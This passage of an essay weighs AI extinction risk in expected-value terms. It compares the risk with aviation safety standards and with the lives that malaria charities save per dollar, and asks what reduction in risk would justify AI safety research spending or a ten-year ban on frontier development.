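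Risks of 1% or 0.1% are not especially small by the standards of safety engineering, either. Aviation authorities expect makers of large airliners to keep catastrophic failures of any one system to about one in a billion flight hours. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison accurately reflects how little risk the public accepts from aircraft. But engineers calculate failure rates from tests, while people inside an AI company, as Axios also notes, can say "10%" to mean that they are enormously uncertain.

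It is much fairer to accuse people of making a Pascal's wager when they count everyone who might ever live. If the future could hold ten million billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would save ten million lives on average, and people could claim that almost any project does that. The case is more convincing if we count only people alive today, as Gowers does. He says that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. His arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but it is hard to know whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much.

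Some malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so giving them $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. To save as many people in expectation, counting only the 8.2 billion now alive, $1 billion of AI safety research would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points.

| Probability of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
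| 10% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 410 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | about 1 in 160 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 4 |

Research could be worth paying for even at the superforecasters' figure, which is below 1%, provided that it works. At 0.01%, it would have to remove about a quarter of the danger to be worth the money. Research could also do harm, for example by making AI seem safe enough to deploy when it isn't.

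More drastic measures are justified only if the risk is higher. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Suppose that, without a ban, AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A ten-year ban would then lead to 60 million more deaths, and it would save more lives than that, in expectation, only if it lowered the probability of extinction by over 0.7 percentage points. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters that the whole risk is only 0.38% could therefore support the research but not the ban. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support both, as long as the ban removed at least a fourteenth of it.
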